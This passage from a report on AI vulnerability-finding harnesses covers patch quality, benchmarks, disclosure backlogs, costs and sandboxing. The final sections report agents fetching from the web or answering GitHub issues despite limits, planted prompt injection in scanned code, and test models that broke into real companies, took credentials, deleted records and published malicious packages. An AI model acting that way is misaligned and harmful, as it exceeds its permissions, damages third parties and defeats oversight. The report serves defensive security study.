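    return NAME_TOO_LONG;
memcpy(name, record->data, record->length);
```

The narrow fix compiles, stops the 24-byte test file and passes the old tests. But the preview feature calls the parser without going through the upload handler, so the same file still overflows the buffer there. An agent attacking the patched program would probably find this quickly. The root-cause fix puts the check next to the copy, where it protects every caller.

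Anthropic says that just telling the model to identify and fix the root cause can be effective. Anthropic also has the model search for other copies of the same mistake and other bugs of the same class. If the parser copies a telephone number without a check a few lines later, this search should find that bug.

The root-cause fix could still cause trouble. Suppose the patched parser rejects a whole file if it contains one long name. Before the patch, an 18-byte name often did no visible harm because the two extra bytes landed in unused memory. Now a customer with one such name can't import any contacts, and a partner company's system that sends an address book every night stops working. The old tests still pass because they contain only short names, and the attacking agent, which looks for crashes, finds none. The maintainers might prefer to enlarge the buffer or shorten the name, but the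 agent can't tell which from the code alone.

One team that worked with Anthropic said its most common problem was that the model made patches as restrictive as possible, so they fixed the vulnerability but cut off other services that the software needed to work.

### The same mistakes in real software

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from PHP, a web programming language. PHP's `range()` function, which builds a list of values between two end points, crashed when one end point was a number and the other an array, because the code mistook the array for text. A cautious patch could return an error whenever either value isn't text at that point in the code. This patch stops the crash and passes PHP's old tests, but it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, a mix of number and text that PHP deliberately allows. The developers'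 fix kept that call working, and they added a test for it, which the cautious patch fails.

A patch can also be in the wrong part of the program. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. When a call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into an array, but a wrong number in one condition meant that it sometimes didn't. The part of mruby that runs the compiled code then treated an ordinary value as the address of an array and read memory it shouldn't. AddressSanitizer reported the crash there, far from the mistake in the compiler. An agent added a check at the crash site, which stopped the original proof of concept, but a similar call could still crash mruby, and some calls silently used the wrong arguments instead of crashing.

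This kind of patch is common. Shen and colleagues examined 81 patches by OpenAI's Codex that stopped the original proof of concept but failed stricter tests, and classed 41 as incomplete checks near the crash. Other agents wrote patches that changed a program's output or deleted the feature that crashed. One agent removed an overflow in nDPI, a library for analysing network traffic, by deleting all the code that extracted details of encrypted connections.

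Patches that reject too much were less common in this study, although they were the main complaint of Anthropic's partner team. The difference may be because the study used C and C++ projects and judged patches mostly on input files, while the partner team was patching software that had to communicate with other services.

### How Cloudflare and Visa handle fixes

At Cloudflare, every confirmed finding comes with a proposed patch. An agent called the Fixer rewrites the patch and its tests in the style of the repository, applies the change and runs the test for that bug before and after. The test must fail on the old code, to show that it detects the bug, and pass on the new code, as evidence that the patch works. If the test still fails after the patch, the harness blocks the change and alerts a person.

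The Fixer runs the full set of tests only in projects where it can't select an individual test. This saves time, but the Fixer could miss a patch that breaks an unrelated feature. Cloudflare says models readily write such patches when left to patch freely. The Fixer therefore never merges code into a product, and a person must review each change. Cloudflare calls the Fixer the newest and slowest part of its system and doesn't report how many of its patches reviewers accept.

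In August, Visa (2026) extended VVAH from finding vulnerabilities to fixing them and validating the fixes. When a fix fails validation, the harness returns structured feedback, so a team can improve the fix without starting over. Visa says some repairs now take hours instead of weeks. Its announcement doesn't specify which tests a fix must pass or how often fixes fail them.

### How often the patches are right

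Meta released AutoPatchBench, an early benchmark for this task, in April 2025. Its simple patch generator could change only one function at a time. Whichever model it used, about 60 percent of its attempts built and stopped the original crash, but only 5 to 11 percent also passed ten minutes of fuzzing and a comparison with the developers' fix. These numbers were probably too high. When security experts examined 44 patches that had passed fuzzing, all from one model, they accepted only 5, while the automatic comparison had accepted 12.

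Later benchmarks use stronger models and different tests. PatchBench moves old bugs into newer versions of their projects and alters the surrounding code, so that a model can't repeat a fix from its training data. Shen and colleagues had found that a quarter of agents' patches closely resembled the developers' published ones on an older benchmark. PatchBench then tests each patch with variations on the original proof of concept and compares the program's output on harmless inputs with the output of a correctly patched version.

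*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark in which the agent has to find the vulnerability as well as patch it, given only the code and a threat model. A patch passes if it blocks the benchmark's exploits and the program's features still work.

| Benchmark | Bugs or tasks | Best system | Stops the original proof | Passes the stricter tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
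| AutoPatchBench-Lite, from Meta | 113 | Several models, with similar results | About 60% | 5–11% |
| PatchBench, from Shen and colleagues | 213 | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| Developers' tests, from Le and colleagues | 112 | OpenCode with Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |
| CWE-bench, from Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | 250 | Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | No separate figure | 67.1% |

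The rows aren't directly comparable. The bugs in PatchBench were chosen because their fix is away from the crash site, so they are harder than an average set of memory bugs. A secure patch can also fail the tests that Le and colleagues took from the developers' fixes if it makes a different design choice. But a maintainer might reject that patch too, so these tests may be a reasonable guide to what a project would accept.

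Spending more on each patch helps only a little. When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task, the best agent's score rose from 59.2 to 61.5 percent. At the $5 limit, all 11 agents failed on the same 67 of the 213 tasks. On CWE-bench, the best agent solved 79.2 percent of tasks in at least one of four attempts, but a team without the benchmark's hidden tests would still have to work out which attempt was right.

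Attacking the patch and repairing it again seems more promising. *P2Patch* (2026) treats each accepted patch as a new target. In tests on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java software, its attacking agent got past an accepted patch in 41 percent of runs. Compared with a single repair, repeated attack and repair raised coverage on separate security tests from 0.781 to 0.847 by one measure and from 0.421 to 0.625 by another. These results support Anthropic's last check, but the scores also show that the attacking agent misses some ways past a patch.

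### Why patching is the bottleneck

Getting patches into production takes much longer than the computer's work on them. Cloudflare's Fixer takes about five minutes per bug, so it could process the 80 bugs in the company's example repository in under seven hours. Even with the advantage of owning the code, Cloudflare takes five days to get the ten or so most urgent fixes into production and 15 to 20 days for the others, because people review the changes and the company releases them in stages.

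In open-source software, whoever finds a bug usually has to wait for a maintainer, often a volunteer, to confirm it and release a fix. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities in open-source software and knew of patches for 97, or 6 percent. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) reported 5,087 disclosures and 629 patches, or 12 percent, on its disclosure dashboard. Over the same period, the number of vulnerabilities without a known patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Not all of these need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request, and warns that they may include false positives.

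Adam Shostack, whose four questions Anthropic uses for threat modelling, criticized the gap in *Vulnerability Finding* (Shostack + Friends Blog), soon after the May figures came out. He argued that if language models can be trusted to develop software, they should be writing patches that work, and that they aren't. He also objected to how much work automated discovery leaves for people. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found it strange that almost none of the vulnerabilities had a patch, and criticized Anthropic for withholding details.

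Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered Shostack directly, but the May update he was discussing, quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog, already contained an explanation. Anthropic said that open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers, that some maintainers had asked it to slow down, and that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. By contrast, companies fixing their own code had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Shostack replied that this number means little without knowing how many vulnerabilities the companies had, or whether some were already known to them.

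The contrast suggests that ownership matters. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports another large number of fixes by a company working on its own systems, though an "issue" there may be much smaller than a vulnerability in a public project.

Anthropic now calls the number of patches "only a lagging indicator of progress" because patches take a long time to create. But delay explains only part of the gap between disclosures and patches, because even if all 629 patches were for vulnerabilities disclosed by 22 May, about 60 percent of those would still have lacked a known patch more than five months later.

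The benchmarks suggest that Shostack is partly right about quality. If a third or more of generated patches are wrong, a maintainer can't safely accept one without understanding the bug, which is much of the work. Better patches would help, but someone would still have to check them.

The security vendor VulnCheck gives a harsher count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which notes that Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings marked only 217 as fixed in November, 15 more than in September. That is probably an undercount, because VulnCheck traced 442 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, to Anthropic's work. VulnCheck also compares the 217 with all 37,966 of Anthropic's candidate findings, though most of those had not reached a maintainer.

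Checking the candidates is also slow. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by October. Anthropic's service, OSS Scanner, sends findings to participating projects without waiting for human review. Its *OSS Scanner* acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and says the service is for those that can keep up with verified reports of serious bugs.

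OSS Scanner gets reports to maintainers sooner, but it leaves them to reject the false ones. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had judged that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities. They had confirmed six, all of low severity, and had yet to assess nine. These figures cover only one project.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time maintainers have before the company publishes a vulnerability from 90 days to 30 for serious bugs and 45 for others, starting with reports sent on or after 1 January 2027. The company argues that keeping a bug private for 90 days is no longer realistic because models can now help write fixes and other models are increasingly likely to find the same bugs. To reduce the burden on maintainers, it says it will include a patch or temporary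 protection where possible and agree on a pace before sending many reports to one project. It will also negotiate longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. The new deadlines don't apply to findings without human review, including those from OSS Scanner.

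## How well do these harnesses work, and how much is due to the model?

Most figures for complete harnesses come from the companies that built them. These companies report how many findings passed their own checks, but seldom how many bugs the harness missed or whether another model would have produced the same findings. A few studies from 2026 vary only the model or only the harness, which gives a better idea of what each contributes.

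### Cloudflare's totals

By 18 June 2026, Cloudflare's discovery harness had produced 20,799 raw candidates, of which about 12,057 (58 percent) survived validation. The other 8,700 or so included duplicates, plausible findings that a person needed to reproduce, and findings that Cloudflare deliberately routed elsewhere, so they weren't all false alarms.

The survivors joined findings from another harness in a pool of 13,841, so the other harness must have supplied about 1,784. Cloudflare's agents then removed 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 findings that were low-risk or filed against the wrong repository:

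13,841 − 5,442 − 1,154 = 7,245

Just over half the pool remained for engineers to act on. Cloudflare also says that its loop cuts lifetime candidates by roughly 65 percent, which appears to come from comparing 7,245 with 20,799. But only the smaller number includes findings from the second harness, so the reduction for Cloudflare's main harness is probably somewhat greater.

The 7,245 findings include configuration errors, risks in outside libraries and bugs that nobody can currently reach from the internet, so an attacker couldn't use all of them. Models did most of the sorting, and Cloudflare doesn't report how many of the findings its engineers accepted.

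None of this gives a miss rate, the share of real bugs in the code that the harness failed to find. Nobody has a complete list of the bugs in 145 repositories, and Cloudflare says that any such figure would be speculative. Cloudflare instead checks whether repeated runs find new bugs, and they do. With its original skill, a single run found only about half of the bugs that several runs found together. Those runs surely missed some too, so a single run must miss at least about half of the real bugs.

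### Mandiant's two days

Google's Mandiant reports that its harness found more than 100 verified, high-severity flaws in two days while Mandiant was investigating the theft of a company's source code. Whoever took the code could have searched it for the same flaws. The headline of Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026) calls the flaws critical, but the article calls them high-severity.

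"Verified" is a stronger claim here than at Cloudflare, because Mandiant's consultants reproduce every confirmed finding by hand. The result is still hard to compare with others because Google doesn't name the company, and the report omits the size of the stolen code and the number of findings the consultants rejected.

Mandiant's own figures, reported by Help Net Security, show that the harness covered tens of millions of lines of code in ten months and produced tens of thousands of findings. These have led to 12 CVE entries, with about a dozen more flaws in disclosure. The ratio of CVE entries to findings would be misleading, because flaws in a client's private code don't normally get a public entry. *Google Cloud unveils AI harness that finds flaws fast* (Tarre, 2026) lists code reviews, penetration tests and simulated attacks among the harness's uses.

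Mandiant grades the harness on vulnerable programs it made itself, since models may remember the answers to public tests. This is sensible, but it means outsiders can't compare the results with those of other harnesses. According to Google Cloud's article, such a harness needs asset inventories, lists of software components, architecture documents and threat intelligence. A team that runs the same model without this material might find far fewer vulnerabilities.

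### A scale for comparing claims

In November 2026, Lbath, Suri and colleagues tried to put such claims on a common scale in *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*. An SoK, or "systematization of knowledge", is a review that organizes a field's existing evidence. The group, which includes researchers at the US standards agency NIST, rated systems on four tasks: finding a vulnerability, validating it, patching it and checking the patch. Each rating combines a level of autonomy with a level of correctness.

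| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A0 | The system contributes nothing to the task |
| A1 | It advises a person, who performs every action |
| A2 | It carries out steps that a person specifies |
| A3 | It plans and runs the task, but a person sets up each target or helps when it gets stuck |
| A4 | It completes the task on a given target with no human help |
| A5 | It chooses its own targets and works across many of them for long periods |
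| C0 | Most results are wrong, so the autonomy level doesn't count |
| C1 | Most results are right, but each is still worth checking |
| C2 | Results are right as often as an expert's, or about 90 percent of the time if no expert rate exists |
| C3 | Results reach the expert level on code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years |

A system's autonomy level is lower if a person helps during the task, but not if they only check the results afterwards. Mandiant's harness would therefore probably rate A3, because it waits for a consultant to approve its threat model, while Cloudflare's could rate A4.

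The highest ratings on real software depend on who can use the system.

| Who can use it | Finding and validating | Patching | Main evidence for finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected partners | A4, C3 | A4, C2 | Outside firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 findings by Anthropic's Mythos Preview |
| Anyone who signs up | A4, C2 | A4, C1 | A security firm confirmed 96% of the findings of Aikido Attack, a commercial agent |
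| Anyone, with open-weight models | A4, C2 | A4, C1, by inference only | 94.5% of the reports from one harness running DeepSeek V4 Pro proved true |

Reviewers often lowered the severity of the 1,752 findings in the first row, so a confirmed finding wasn't necessarily serious. A5 appears only in the AI companies' internal tests, where agents attacked outside systems that nobody had chosen for them.

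Correctness on this scale is the share of reported results that are right. Lbath and colleagues chose this measure because people can check the bugs an agent reports but can't count the ones it misses, which is also why Cloudflare didn't give a miss rate. An agent could therefore reach the expert level by reporting nine obvious bugs and one false alarm in a program with hundreds of bugs.

The rating for open-weight models rests on *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro alongside many other models. DeepSeek's reports were the most reliable of any model tested, but it found only 50 confirmed security flaws per run. GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, found 121. Because only 85 percent of its reports were correct, GLM-5.3 would rate only C1, but many security teams would surely prefer it.

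The ratings also involve a good deal of judgment. AI agents gathered more than 50,000 sources and proposed the ratings, which two of the authors reviewed. When the two first scored 16 recent cases, they agreed with the agents on the autonomy level of only 10. After they spelled out their scoring rules and the agents started over, they agreed on 15. The evidence is strongest for finding and validating bugs, where outside parties confirmed the top results for both partner-only and public systems. The evidence for checking patches comes mostly from the developers.

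Each rating applies to a harness and a model together, so it doesn't show how much of the result is due to either one. The dates show that autonomous bug-finding clearly didn't require a restricted model. Agents were finding and validating vulnerabilities at A4 by mid-2025 and reached C2 that August, about eight months before Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to partners. So far, though, only systems limited to partners have reached C3.

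### One harness, many models

Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 combinations of model and agent software through deepsec, the harness that Vercel published in May. Their target was a real program that passes requests to language models, with about 150 files to examine. Although its code was public, its vulnerabilities had not been published, so the models could not have memorized a list of them.

Deepsec uses simple text patterns to pick out suspicious files. An agent then investigates those files, and the same model reviews the findings in a separate session. The researchers merged reports of the same flaw, had a model from a different family check each one against the source code, and tested the findings with proofs of concept. They ran each combination twice, and the table shows some of the averages.

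| Model | Confirmed security flaws per run | False or unresolved reports | Model cost per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 121.0 | 15.0% | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105.5 | 10.6% | $0.11 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 96.0 | 8.8% | $0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0 | 5.9% | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5 | 6.5% | $1.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5 | 15.8% | $1.34 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 50.0 | 5.5% | $0.50 |
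| Gemma-4-31B | 21.0 | 20.8% | $0.01 |

The choice of model matters, since the best one tested found almost six times as many flaws as Gemma. But more expensive models don't reliably find more. GPT-5.6 Luna found more flaws than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, at about an eighth of the cost per flaw. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the models ran in different harnesses. The GPT models ran in Codex, the Claude models in Claude Code's software, and most others in a minimal agent called mini-SWE-agent. None of the 24 models was a restricted one like Mythos Preview, and several have newer successors.

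The 48 runs together found 265 distinct security flaws. GLM-5.3 found the most of any model, with 160 (60 percent) in its two runs, and 38 flaws were each found by only one model. Cloudflare had already said that each model it tries finds a different share of the bugs. These results are better evidence for that claim, and they come from people who don't sell the harness. A team may gain more from adding a cheap second model than from repeating a scan with an expensive one.

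The researchers confirmed another 65 defects in the program that none of the 48 runs had reported, though some may be ordinary bugs. The harness also had models review their own findings, and they wrongly discarded about a tenth of the distinct defects they had correctly found.

### The same model in different harnesses

For four of the models, Galea Curmi and Wilde also varied the agent's input. The minimal prompt was only a request to review the code for security vulnerabilities. Deepsec's engineered prompt added a list of vulnerability types, rules for rating severity and advice on avoiding false positives. A third version added a map of which functions call which and where an attacker's input enters the code. They built this map with CodeQL, a program-analysis tool.

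The first three columns of numbers show confirmed security flaws per run. The last column compares the minimal prompt with the third version on a score that gives 5 points for each critical flaw, 4 for high, 3 for medium and 2 for low.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt and map | Change in weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 | +2% |
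| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 | +20% |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 | +36% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 | +86% |

The paper emphasizes the last column, where weaker models gain more from a better harness. This is probably right as a broad pattern, but the other columns show that not every part of the harness helped every model. The engineered prompt helped all four models, but adding the map helped only Gemma and erased most of GLM-5.1's gain from the prompt. The headline figures of 86 and 2 percent measure the prompt and the map together, although three of the models did better with the prompt alone.

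The largest harness effect in the study was on GLM-5.1, a mid-range open-weight model. It found 30.5 flaws with the minimal prompt and 71.5 with the better one, close to what GPT-5.5 found with the minimal prompt. But the cost rose from $13 to about $71 a run, and the share of false or unresolved reports rose from 13 to 28 percent. Some of the gain may come from the agent doing more work.

A better harness improved Gemma's results but did not make up for the weaker model. Gemma's best result was roughly double its worst, but still less than a third of what GPT-5.5 found with the minimal prompt.

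These numbers are rough, because each setting was run only twice and a model's yield with the minimal prompt could change by a third between runs. In a separate test on 21 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, each of the four models found one or two more with the map than without it, a very small difference in the same direction.

A harness feature also has to suit the model. In another version of the experiment, the agent could look up parts of a code map on demand. GPT-5.5 used this tool in every batch of files, while Gemma used it in 3 of 32 batches in each run. GPT-5.5 still found slightly fewer flaws than it had with the minimal prompt.

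The study doesn't measure the effect of letting agents run code, which may be the most important part of a harness. Both prompts told the agents to read the code and not to run it. Cloudflare says its biggest improvement came from running code, so the full effect of a harness could be considerably larger than the study found.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, tested agents that could run code. They gave each agent the same ten tasks from CyberGym, the benchmark of known vulnerabilities. An agent received the project and the point where input enters, and had to find an input that crashed the program. Three of the agents used the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro:

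| Agent | Tasks with a crash | Total model cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 10 of 10 | $8.58 |
| EnIGMA | 5 of 10 | $21.06 |
| Cybench's agent | 5 of 10 | $49.34 |

With the same model, the best agent, OpenCode, succeeded twice as often for less than half the money. OpenCode is a general coding agent, while the other two came out of security research. Lu and colleagues suspect that those two lose useful information because they simply cut off the older part of a long conversation, though the experiment didn't test this. Each agent tried each task only once.

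A harness can also prevent a capable model from reporting what it finds. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several AI tools on 20 web applications with 108 known vulnerabilities. All of them work for Snyk, whose conventional code scanner was also tested and found the most vulnerabilities, 89. Claude Code's security-review command, running Opus 5, found 85, and together the two tools found 101.

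The review command has a built-in policy that excludes one class of vulnerability and restricts two others, probably to avoid false alarms. Opus 5 found 9 of the test's 20 vulnerabilities in these classes with the review command, and 16 with an ordinary audit prompt. The model could evidently find flaws that the policy discouraged it from reporting.

Deepsec lost even more before any model ran, because its text patterns selected a file from only 56 of the 108 vulnerable paths through the code. A stronger model would do little for the other 52. The same first step chose the files in Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, which may be one reason even GPT-5.5 gained so little there from a better prompt.

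The model still made a difference inside a fixed harness. With the same command, prompt and reasoning effort, Opus 5 found 14 vulnerabilities that the cheaper Sonnet 5 missed, and Sonnet 5 found 2 that Opus 5 missed. But in OpenAI's Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Sol cost 35 times as much as GPT-5.6 Luna and matched 11 fewer vulnerabilities. This result depends partly on the scoring, which usually required a tool to point within two lines of both the place where the attacker's input enters and the dangerous operation it reaches. Sol identified the right file for 80 vulnerabilities but met this stricter rule for only 34. Many of the reports that failed the rule might still be useful to a developer.

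A more elaborate harness is not automatically better, as an experiment with ordinary programming shows. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on 58 chains of coding requests, first in mini-SWE-agent and then in three other harnesses. None of the three raised any model's success rate, and the rate clearly fell in 5 of the 12 comparisons. A harness seems to help when it supplies something the model lacks, such as good instructions or a place to test its guesses, and to hurt when it hides files or discards information.

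### Finding new bugs with ordinary models

Niels Provos, a security engineer who has worked at Google and Stripe, makes a stronger claim for the harness in an August 2026 article for APNIC, the organization that manages internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. He argues that the ability to find new vulnerabilities is in the harness and not only in restricted models like Mythos Preview. His evidence comes from IronCurtain, an open-source harness he built.

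In IronCurtain, a coordinating agent decides which specialist agent works next. It relies on a journal where the other agents record their results, and it never reads the target's code. Each agent starts with an empty context window and reads what it needs from disk. Provos reports new vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects, and describes two of these runs in detail, along with an earlier test on a bug that Anthropic had already published.

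| Target | Model | What the harness did | Where Provos helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD networking code with a known bug from 1998 | Sonnet 4.6 | Identified the bug by reading the code, but produced no proof | Chose the code, then steered Opus 4.6 by hand until it reproduced the crash |
| A media framework | Opus 4.6 | Found an unknown vulnerability and confirmed it in a partial test | Guided the test of the complete program, where a shortage of memory had hidden the bug |
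| A widely used library | GLM 5.1 | Found an 18-year-old memory bug and produced a test that confirmed it | Led a separate analysis with Opus 4.7 to judge how serious it was |

The OpenBSD test is the weakest evidence. Provos had added the faulty code to OpenBSD himself in 1998, and he pointed the harness at it after Anthropic had announced the bug. Finding a flaw in code known to contain one is much easier than searching a whole operating system. The manual work led him to improve the prompts and the journal, and he says later investigations ran without steering, apart from the help with confirming and rating their findings.

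The run with GLM 5.1 is more persuasive because Provos changed only the model, and the harness still found a new vulnerability and confirmed it without help. Finding the bug would probably count as A4 on Lbath and colleagues' scale, although one success does not measure correctness.

Provos's results don't show that the harness accounts for most of the success, because he didn't run the models without IronCurtain and he used GLM 5.1 and Opus on different libraries. A smaller version of Qwen 3.5 couldn't run the workflow. He accepts that a model must still meet a minimum quality, but argues that ordinary models now meet it. This more modest conclusion fits the other studies well. Provos is withholding the projects' names until they publish the new bugs, so outsiders can't check them yet.

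### What a scan costs

Published costs cover very different amounts of work.

| Source | Who built the harness | Unit of work | Model cost or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| APNIC | Provos, who reports the figures | One investigation of a medium-sized codebase | About $30 with Sonnet 4.6 or $150 with Opus 4.6 |
| Galea Curmi and Wilde | Vercel | One scan of about 150 files with the engineered prompt | From $0.22 with Gemma to about $135 with Gemini 3.5 Flash |
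| Lu and colleagues | Various other developers | One search from a known entry point | $0.86 to $4.93 on average, depending on the agent |
| Cloudflare | Cloudflare, which reports the figures | One repository of about 30,000 lines | 3 to 4 hours, with no price given |

Using a model with a lower price per token doesn't always make a scan cheaper. In Provos's investigations, GLM 5.1 used an average of 27 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process and providers charge for), compared with about 10 million for the Claude models. As a result, GLM 5.1 cost about as much as Sonnet, which has a higher price per token.

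Lu and colleagues found that, across 200 runs, agents spent 43 percent of their tokens on finding and understanding the relevant code, and another 17 percent on working out what was wrong with it and how to trigger the flaw. The same two activities accounted for more than two thirds of the obstacles in failed runs. Agents often reread code because they had lost track of how the input reached it.

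The researchers tried four existing methods for saving tokens, but these lowered the total cost while keeping the same success in only about a quarter of the comparisons. Their own tool keeps a lasting record of how input travels through the program. In a test on only 20 tasks, it cut costs by 18 percent in Codex and 24 percent in OpenCode without reducing success.

Nearly all the computing in Cloudflare's scans goes into hunting for bugs. Each later pass to fill gaps uses about half as much computing as the first, so a hunt with two further passes uses twice as much as one without. Between 50 and 200 agents can work at once, so a scan of a few hours may involve hundreds of hours of agent time. The longest scan took just over 14 hours. Cloudflare therefore runs full scans only occasionally and recommends smaller harnesses for checking each new change.

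None of these figures includes the time people spend on the results. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, a GPT-5.5 scan with the engineered prompt cost $108 and left about 92 security reports to read, including false ones. Even at 15 minutes each, an engineer would need about 23 hours to read them, which would cost far more than the scan.

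## Why do these agents need a sandbox?

A harness needs a sandbox mainly because its agents run code. Cloudflare's scans improved most when its agents could compile and run code, but the program under test is probably faulty, the harness gives it input meant to make it fail, and a language model decides what to try next. A sandbox limits the damage this can do and gives agents a place to test whether a suspected bug is real.

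### Reading code and running it

An agent that only reads source code needs the files, a way to search them and a connection to the model. It doesn't run the address-book importer from earlier sections, so the parser can't overflow a buffer, and the agent's worst mistake is usually a wrong report.

When the harness compiles the importer and runs it on a malformed address book, the importer has the same permissions as the account that started it. On a developer's laptop, that account can usually read the developer's documents, open network connections and start other programs. The harness also runs other unfamiliar code, including the project's build scripts, code that some outside libraries run during installation, and new programs the agent writes to test its guesses. Google warns that AI models sometimes generate code that breaks the host, the machine on which everything runs. Its guide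 to Mantis therefore has a "No Host-Run" rule, which allows generated code to run outside a sandbox only if a person is reading it.

Anthropic says a container is enough for an agent that reads code, but the target and the proofs of concept should run in a full virtual machine or a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel (the core of an operating system). A container makes sense only if the agent can't do anything except read. Coding agents normally have a command line, so an agent told only to read could still run a program unless the harness removes that ability.

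### Why memory bugs are the hard case

Suppose the harness tests the web shop from the first section, which lets one customer see another's invoice. The shop lacks a check but otherwise does what its source code specifies, so an engineer can read the code and predict roughly what the test will do. It will request a page and get the wrong invoice.

The effects of memory bugs are much harder to predict from the source code, because an attacker's extra bytes may overwrite data that determines which instructions run next. Even if the importer's code never deletes files or contacts other machines, an attacker who controls the running process can make it do both if the process's account has permission.

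A program must go through the kernel to open a file or send data over a network. The kernel checks whether the process has permission, but it can't detect that an attacker now controls the process. The importer might have its own rule, such as writing only to the contacts folder, but that rule is part of the program the attacker has taken over, so it no longer protects the host.

The Linux kernel, a very large program written mostly in C, can have bugs too. A corrupted process can send it requests that the importer's programmers would never have written, and if one of these triggers a kernel bug, the attacker may gain control of the whole machine. An ordinary container offers little protection because its processes share the host's kernel. gVisor and microVMs both put another kernel between the process and the host's kernel. Google suggests gVisor for running crash tests that an AI model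 has written.

Most crashes do no harm. The importer's test record, with its 24-byte name, would normally just end the process, and AddressSanitizer would stop it at the copy. But AddressSanitizer is a debugging tool that misses some errors, and it can't contain an attacker. Some agents also go beyond a crash to show what an attacker could achieve, and when they succeed, they take control of the program.

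Proving other kinds of bugs can be just as dangerous. To prove command injection, the agent makes the target run a command the agent chooses. This works whatever language the target is written in, so a harness for Python or Java code needs isolation too.

### The sandbox's own threat model

A corrupted target is only one of the dangers a sandbox has to deal with.

| Source of danger | Example | What limits the damage |
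|---|---|---|
| The target program | A corrupted importer reads private files or attacks the kernel | A strong boundary between the process and the host |
| The agent | It contacts an outside service to get its task done | Blocking whatever the task doesn't require |
| Whoever wrote the scanned code | A comment contains instructions for the agent | No credentials or outside connections within reach |
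| Whoever set up the sandbox | They leave the network open by mistake | Testing the boundary before each run |

Agents can exceed their task even when no attacker is involved. One team that worked with Anthropic told a model it had no network access, but the model discovered that it could fetch from GitHub, a code-hosting website. Another team saw an agent answer a GitHub issue (a public bug report or question) during a scan. Anthropic says neither action was malicious, but both showed the need to enforce limits through code and configuration. Mantis's skills include instructions to run tests in containers with networking disabled, but Google similarly warns that an agent may mistakenly skip this step.

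An agent may also follow instructions that someone has planted in the code, an attack called prompt injection. Agents that look for vulnerabilities are particularly exposed because they read so much text by strangers, including comments, documentation and outside libraries. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports that Mozilla's 0DIN, which looks for security flaws in AI systems, showed that a repository that looks clean can expose Claude Code to planted instructions and put credentials at risk.

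Planted text can do harm even if nothing leaves the sandbox. Google is considering a version of Mantis that rewrites its own instructions after each scan. Text planted in a file could then make it ignore a whole class of vulnerability in all future scans. The sandbox wouldn't prevent this, so Google says a person must always approve changes to the instructions.

Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, make all these dangers worse. Developers' machines often store keys to a company's cloud account in ordinary files. With such a key and a network connection, an agent or a corrupted target could change systems outside the sandbox without breaking out of it. Anthropic's rule is that the agent should never have access to credentials.

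### The 2026 testing incidents

In the first seven months of 2026, AI models being tested repeatedly took hostile action against real organisations. The tests were mostly capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden information. To measure what the models could do, Anthropic and OpenAI had them tested without some or all of the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

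Most of the incidents happened in tests by Irregular, a company that AI developers hire to assess their models. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). OpenAI (2026) disclosed one on 4 August, and ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company, adding to worries* (2026) covered Meta's announcement two days later. In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth case. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reported that Google then confirmed three break-ins by its Gemini model. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a separate incident in the institute's own tests.

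| Model | Problem with the test | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Internet open by mistake | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Internet open by mistake; fictional target shared a real company's name | Took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Internet open by mistake | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database |
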